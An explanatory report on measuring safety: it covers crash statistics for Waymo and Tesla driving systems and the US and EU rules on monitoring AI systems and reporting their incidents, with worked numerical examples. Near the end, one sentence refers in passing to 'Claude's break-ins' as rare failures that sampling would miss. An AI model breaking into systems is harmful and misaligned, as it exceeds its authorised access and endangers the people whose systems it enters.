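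The average human driver is a low standard in some respects, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, accounted for vehicle age when they compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers has to be estimated, because exact figures for how many miles people drive in that state are not readily available. Scanlon and colleagues cite one estimate that adjusted overall crash rates using studies that recorded people's everyday driving.

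### Minor crashes as a stand-in for deaths

Waymo's 2020 paper *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* argued that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Minor collisions can stand in for deaths only if the same faults cause both and the ratio between them is about the same for driverless cars as for people. Companies and police also have to record minor collisions equally well, which they don't. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour, and few people would call the police about such a collision.

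Waymo's own results show that the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes can differ between human drivers and driverless cars. By Waymo's benchmarks, about one in 18 injury crashes among human drivers involves a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 61 for Waymo's cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, but there were three.

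The error could also go the other way. Suppose a car almost never scrapes another vehicle but, once in every 50 million miles on average, fails to recognise someone lying in the road and kills them. It would have an excellent record on minor crashes but nearly twice the death rate of human drivers. A company that had driven 10 million miles would have an 82% chance of never having seen this failure. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, about five such deaths would be expected, so its low count of serious crashes is better evidence of safety than any record on minor crashes.

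Simulations provide some further evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash to begin, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations test only situations in which people have died, and a driverless car may make mistakes that people don't.

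### Tesla's comparisons and easier roads

Tesla sells systems that steer and control speed while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. It published quarterly safety figures for the older system, Autopilot, from 2018, counting crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. The Autopian reports that Tesla recorded one crash for every 6.88 million miles on Autopilot in the second quarter of 2024.

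*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's crash figures up to March 2021. Teslas on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with only safety features such as automatic braking. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30% of manual miles. In a large study of ordinary drivers, the crash rate per mile was about twice as high off freeways as on them.

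If freeways have a crash rate of 1 and other roads have a rate of 2.01, the roads alone would give these averages:

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Manual driving: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Because of the types of road it is used on, Autopilot would have about 37% fewer crashes even if it made no difference to safety. Goodall found that adjusting for road type reduced its advantage from 43% to 10%.

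The size of this correction depends on which crashes one counts. Goodall chose severe and police-reportable crashes as the closest match to Tesla's definition. The same study of drivers found slightly more airbag deployments per mile on freeways than elsewhere, 29 per 100 million miles against 26. Adjusting for roads with those rates would raise Autopilot's advantage to about 47%. The airbag rates rest on only about nine crashes, so they are weak evidence in Tesla's favour, but the 10% figure is also uncertain. Tesla could settle this by publishing its crashes and miles by type of road.

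Tesla has also changed its comparison group. In January 2023 it merged two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, and revised its past figures. For the first quarter of 2021, it had originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million manual miles with the features and 102.2 without them. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) found that the merged figure was 101.6, which would imply that almost nobody used the features. Yet automatic braking is on by default in every Tesla, and drivers of other makes leave similar systems on 93% of the time. Autopilot's advantage that quarter is about 50% against the original figure for driving with the features, but nearly 80% against the merged figure. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and events in which no restraint deployed, which doesn't explain the pattern. Goodall considers unusual definitions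 and missing data as possible causes, and asks for clarification.

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works on city streets. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) summarises Tesla's figures as one minor collision per 1.5 million miles with the system and one per 0.23 million for the average driver. The average driver's rate is about 6.5 times as high, a difference too large for freeway driving alone to explain. Goodall also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise its crash rates by 11%. If that correction and the one for roads applied to the newer system, the average driver's rate would still be about 3.7 times as high. The remaining difference could come from the system, newer cars, more careful owners, or differences in how Tesla and the police record collisions.

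### When drivers take over

Drivers of these cars also choose when to use the system, which can make it look safer than it is. Suppose 80 million miles are easy, with 0.2 crashes per million, and 20 million are hard, with 1 crash per million, whether the system or a person is driving. If people use the system on the easy miles and drive the hard ones themselves, the system has 16 crashes in 80 million miles and people have 20 in 20 million. The system appears to be 80% safer, although it has not prevented any crashes.

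An entry in the AI Incident Database argues that drivers may take over because road conditions have worsened, such as when lane markings are poor or rain is heavy. A company can attribute to the system any crash in the first few seconds after a handover, but the difficult miles that follow still count as manual driving. The entry suggests comparing all miles driven in cars that have the system with all miles driven in cars that don't. This would remove the effect of drivers choosing when to switch it on, though buyers and non-buyers would still differ.

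Supervision also hides failures. If a system would crash every 10,000 miles on its own and its driver prevents 99.5% of those crashes, the record shows one crash per 2 million miles, which is better than Tesla's figure for the average driver. Tesla can fairly say that its customers use the system with a driver, and that its record should be judged on that basis. But the record doesn't show how the system would perform without the driver. Waymo's cars travel with nobody at the wheel, so their record does show driverless performance, although the cars sometimes request information from remote staff.

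### What companies have to report

Since June 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. They must report all the crashes they know of for vehicles that can drive without constant supervision, but only severe ones for systems that need it, like Tesla's. NHTSA amended the order for the third time in 2025. The new form dropped the zip code of the crash in June, and NHTSA restored it in September.

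The order covers only crashes that a company knows about, so a company that detects more of its crashes can appear less safe. Streetsblog California's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) explains that Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, while some other carmakers relied on customers' claims. If two companies' cars each had 100 severe crashes, and one company learned of 95 while the other learned of 40, the first company's cars would appear more than twice as dangerous.

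Companies also don't have to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the federal data alone. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, want every developer to publish its mileage. As far as they know, only Waymo has released it in enough detail to match it with crashes.

One alternative is to study what share of crashes each type makes up. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, using reports from every company that files them. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues found. But shares alone can mislead. Rear-end crashes have come to make up half of Waymo's injury crashes, even though they happen half as often as with human drivers.

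One company's crash record also doesn't show that another company's cars are safe. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that the driverless cars of Cruise, a rival company, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

### New cities and new software

Waymo's expansion into Atlanta is a useful test of whether good results carry over to a new city. Waymo (2026) first included the city in its analysis in June 2026. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there and had been in about 7 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 56. This is strong evidence that the reduction in injuries carried over.

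Waymo also reports "100%" fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also had none, human drivers would have had about ten, so the same "100%" is much stronger evidence that its cars are safer.

Like Waymo's other cities, Atlanta gets little snow. In all of them, Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, a limitation that analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also raise. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. They also don't cover freeways, where Waymo has only limited mileage, though Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have prepared separate human benchmarks for freeway driving.

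Software updates pose a similar problem, because Waymo combines the miles driven by every version. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were wrong to judge a car by its miles alone, because developers also have evidence from before the car reaches the road. By the same reasoning, miles driven by an older version are evidence about a newer one, but the more the software has changed, the weaker that evidence is.

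A total over many software versions can also hide a bad update. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers for 10 million miles. They would have about two serious-injury crashes, and Waymo's overall reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 95% to 92%. Airbag deployments would give a clearer warning, with about 16 instead of the usual 3, but only if someone examined those miles separately. Scanlon and colleagues suggest reporting a rolling window of recent miles alongside the total. Outsiders can already do something similar for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes with every data release.

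## Official guidance and legal duties on monitoring

US crash reports on driverless cars omit mileage, and rules on monitoring other AI systems have similar gaps. To rely on a company's failure rate, an outsider needs to know how much use it covers and which target population it represents. The outsider also needs independent access to the records, as well as evidence that the monitor catches the failures it is meant to catch. Current rules in the European Union and the United States leave most of this to companies.

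### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, sorts monitoring into six kinds. For the report, they reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in spring 2025. The workshops drew 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 people at a larger event for companies and researchers.

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
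| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether people get good output and can understand the system |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system's wider effects are good for people |

NIST AI 800-4 lists problems with monitoring AI systems but sets no requirements. The list reflects the concerns of attendees and the papers NIST collected, so a problem that came up often isn't necessarily the most harmful. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, invites comments on how the institute can best support people who monitor AI systems.

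Monitoring often lacks ground truth, meaning a correct answer to compare with each output. In real use, correct answers may arrive late, cost a lot or never exist. This makes it hard to interpret drift, a term engineers use both for a change in inputs and for a gradual loss of accuracy. Software can detect a change in inputs without correct answers, but the change may not affect accuracy. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the software may flag its images as different even though the AI system reads them just as well. Accuracy can also fall when inputs look the same, as when criminals invent a fraud that uses ordinary-looking payments and a fraud detector misses it.

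Detecting a loss of accuracy directly requires labelled cases. If a system's accuracy fell from 95% to 93%, an operator would need about 2,200 labelled cases from before the fall and 2,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual 5% significance test. At 50 labelled cases a week, each sample would take 44 weeks to collect.

Attendees also described logs scattered across separate systems. If a request passes through three components and each loses a tenth of its logs at random, only 73% of requests leave a complete trace. Losses do more damage when they aren't random, such as when a component that crashes also fails to save its log, so the missing traces are the ones with failures. Some use never reaches a company's logs, because employees may ask a chatbot certain questions from a personal account.

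Rao and colleagues found too little research on how people and AI systems change each other over time. One attendee asked what happens to drift monitoring when operators act quickly on its findings. Hospitals have this problem when staff respond to a correct alert and prevent the illness it predicted.

A developer may also not know how people use its model unless its customers monitor that use and report what they find. Companies have little incentive to publish incidents. Attendees complained that they had no agreed standards for what to measure, and one said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. NIST AI 800-4 does not provide those standards. A company could run all six kinds of monitoring without counting total use, defining a target population or testing its monitor.

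### The European Union's monitoring duty

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them. Providers are the companies that put a system on the market, and high-risk systems include tools for hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse relevant data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let them judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as data quality, logging and human oversight. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

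Each provider needs a monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The data can come from the organisations that use the system (deployers) or from other sources. But the duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement agencies, so a provider of policing software might never see the patrol records it would need to detect a feedback loop.

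Article 72 doesn't require providers to count total use, define a target population, give outsiders access or test how many failures their monitoring misses. The words "actively and systematically" should rule out simply waiting for complaints. But a provider could still rely on data from its most cooperative customers, who may also run the system best.

The Commission originally had the power to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this power with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now fit monitoring to their own organisation, but outsiders will find the results harder to compare because companies may define failures or count cases differently.

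The Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Both now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU did not postpone Article 72, which covers monitoring, or Article 73, which covers incident reports. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in one group of regulated products. As of December 2026, the monitoring duty is therefore formally in force, but the rules that determine which systems it covers and what those systems must achieve are not.

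Many older systems will remain exempt even after those dates. If a type of high-risk system is already on the market when the new rules start, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption is a poor fit for monitoring because a system with an unchanged design can still get worse when its users change, and its provider would have no duty under the Act to check.

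### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
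- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague. The Commission issued draft guidance in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final version had not appeared by summer 2026.

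Providers would discover many of these incidents through the monitoring that Article 72 requires. If a hiring system starts rejecting qualified women more often, individual applicants may not notice, but a provider that tracks outcomes could. Providers that monitor well will therefore tend to report more incidents than competitors that monitor badly, even if their systems are equally harmful, as with car companies' crash reports. Article 73 reports also cover individual incidents, so they don't by themselves give the authorities a failure rate.

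General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that started to apply in August 2025. Companies whose models pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

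A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet their duties for these models. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter includes measures for managing risks, including those from models that act as agents. Companies that sign up to the chapter commit to monitoring their models after release, for example through user feedback, and to giving some independent evaluators free access to them. Evaluators can use that access to run stress tests, but they would still need deployment data to learn how often the tested conditions arise.

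### The FDA's questions about medical devices

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. The agency said that many evaluations rely mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which don't predict how a device will perform as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. It asked which metrics people use, where their data come from, how they combine automated monitoring with expert review, and what prompts them to investigate further.

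The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was for discussion only and proposed no policy, so it does not require anyone to supply a denominator, define a target population, give outsiders access to records or validate a monitor. The request is part of a longer shift from an early idea for a new approval route for adaptive algorithms towards oversight of a device's whole life, which the law firm Fenwick describes in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

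The FDA's questions leave out some of the hardest problems. In its request, the FDA uses data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing, although a change in inputs and a loss of accuracy need different checks. It also doesn't directly ask how to evaluate a device whose warnings can change the outcome they predict, such as a sepsis alert.

The FDA can also approve changes to a device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might let a company retrain an image reader on scans from new machines if the retrained reader still passes a specified test.

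Such plans make it quicker to fix problems that monitoring finds. But they govern changes the manufacturer makes, and drift can happen without any. Approving a plan to retrain on recent patients' data could also mean approving a mistake in advance, if the device's own warnings have changed those patients' outcomes.

### Why incident databases cannot give a failure rate

Rao and colleagues list three public databases that collect incidents from many AI systems: the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), the AI Incident Database, and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, and developers can use several similar cases to decide what to test for. The European Commission (2025) aims in its draft guidance to align reports under the AI Act with the OECD's framework where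 possible, which would make it easier to combine cases.

The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

The table shows three imaginary systems with 100 reports each.

| System | Uses | Failure rate | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1% | 100 |
| B | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 |
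| C | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100% | 100 |

System A fails 10,000 times as often as system C, but no one can tell them apart using a database that holds only the reports. A legal duty to report raises the share of failures reported, but only among failures the company knows about, and total use stays unknown unless someone publishes it. Without that figure, a doubling of reports in a year could mean that the system has become less reliable or that it has twice as many users.

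The mix of cases in incident databases can also be misleading. Workshop attendees told NIST that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and each database has its own criteria. A death is more likely to make the news than a thousand slightly unfair loan decisions. Harm spread thinly over many people may not be visible in any individual case.

Comparing incident databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from all of them. Suppose database X lists 100 incidents, database Y lists 80, and 40 appear in both. Y then contains 40% of the incidents in X. If Y also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 80 ÷ 0.4, or 200, of which 60 are in neither database. This works only if an incident in X is no more likely than any other to be in Y. When both databases rely on the news, prominent incidents tend to appear in both and obscure ones in neither, so the true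 total is probably above 200. Calculating a failure rate would also require a figure for total use.

### Privacy, cost and customers' data

Heavier monitoring duties would have some drawbacks. People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell only a therapist, and more monitoring means more people or programs read them. Removing names isn't always enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the timestamps and details in an incident report could help someone identify the user of an AI agent. Comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially when agents do long tasks or people have to review the results. Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets or creating evidence for lawsuits.

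Developers also see little of what their business customers do with a model, and privacy commitments to those customers may prevent anyone from sharing the logs. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, has no central record of how the model is used and can't withdraw it.

Aggregate reporting would address part of the privacy objection, because a customer could tell the developer how many times it used a system and how many failures of each type it found without sending any text. Companies can also disclose total use without revealing how their products work. OpenAI has published ChatGPT's message volume, and Waymo publishes its mileage.

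However, privacy rules that withhold small counts can hide many failures from the developer. If 500 customers have four failures each and every customer withholds counts below five, the developer will see none of the 2,000 failures. Adding up the customers' counts before withholding small totals would avoid this, but the customers would need to trust whoever did the adding.

The cost objection is strongest against monitoring everything. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases contain no failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1%, whether the system handled a million cases or a billion. Sampling won't find failures as rare as Claude's break-ins, so a duty to detect them would require much wider and more expensive monitoring.

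Outsiders who see only aggregate figures have to rely on the company's own count. An on-site audit can check that count without making the records public. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office enter a company's premises, examine and copy records, demand explanations and order access to AI systems. The office can also appoint independent experts and order a company to keep data, so that logs remain available for sampling. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and the EU's rules on access to its files give business secrets some protection.

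These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office would oversee ChatGPT, while national authorities would oversee an agent that a bank built on OpenAI's model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several countries had not yet appointed their authorities by summer 2026.

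The Omnibus allows inspections but does not require auditors to draw a random sample or test a company's monitor. An auditor who did both could estimate how often the system fails and how many failures the monitor misses from a few thousand records. Suppose the monitor flags failures in 0.2% of cases, and experts who label 5,000 random cases find 25 failures, only 10 of which the monitor had flagged. The estimated failure rate is about 0.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 0.7%, and the monitor misses about 60% of failures. The experts would have to read all 5,000 cases, but the company could publish the result without releasing any of them.
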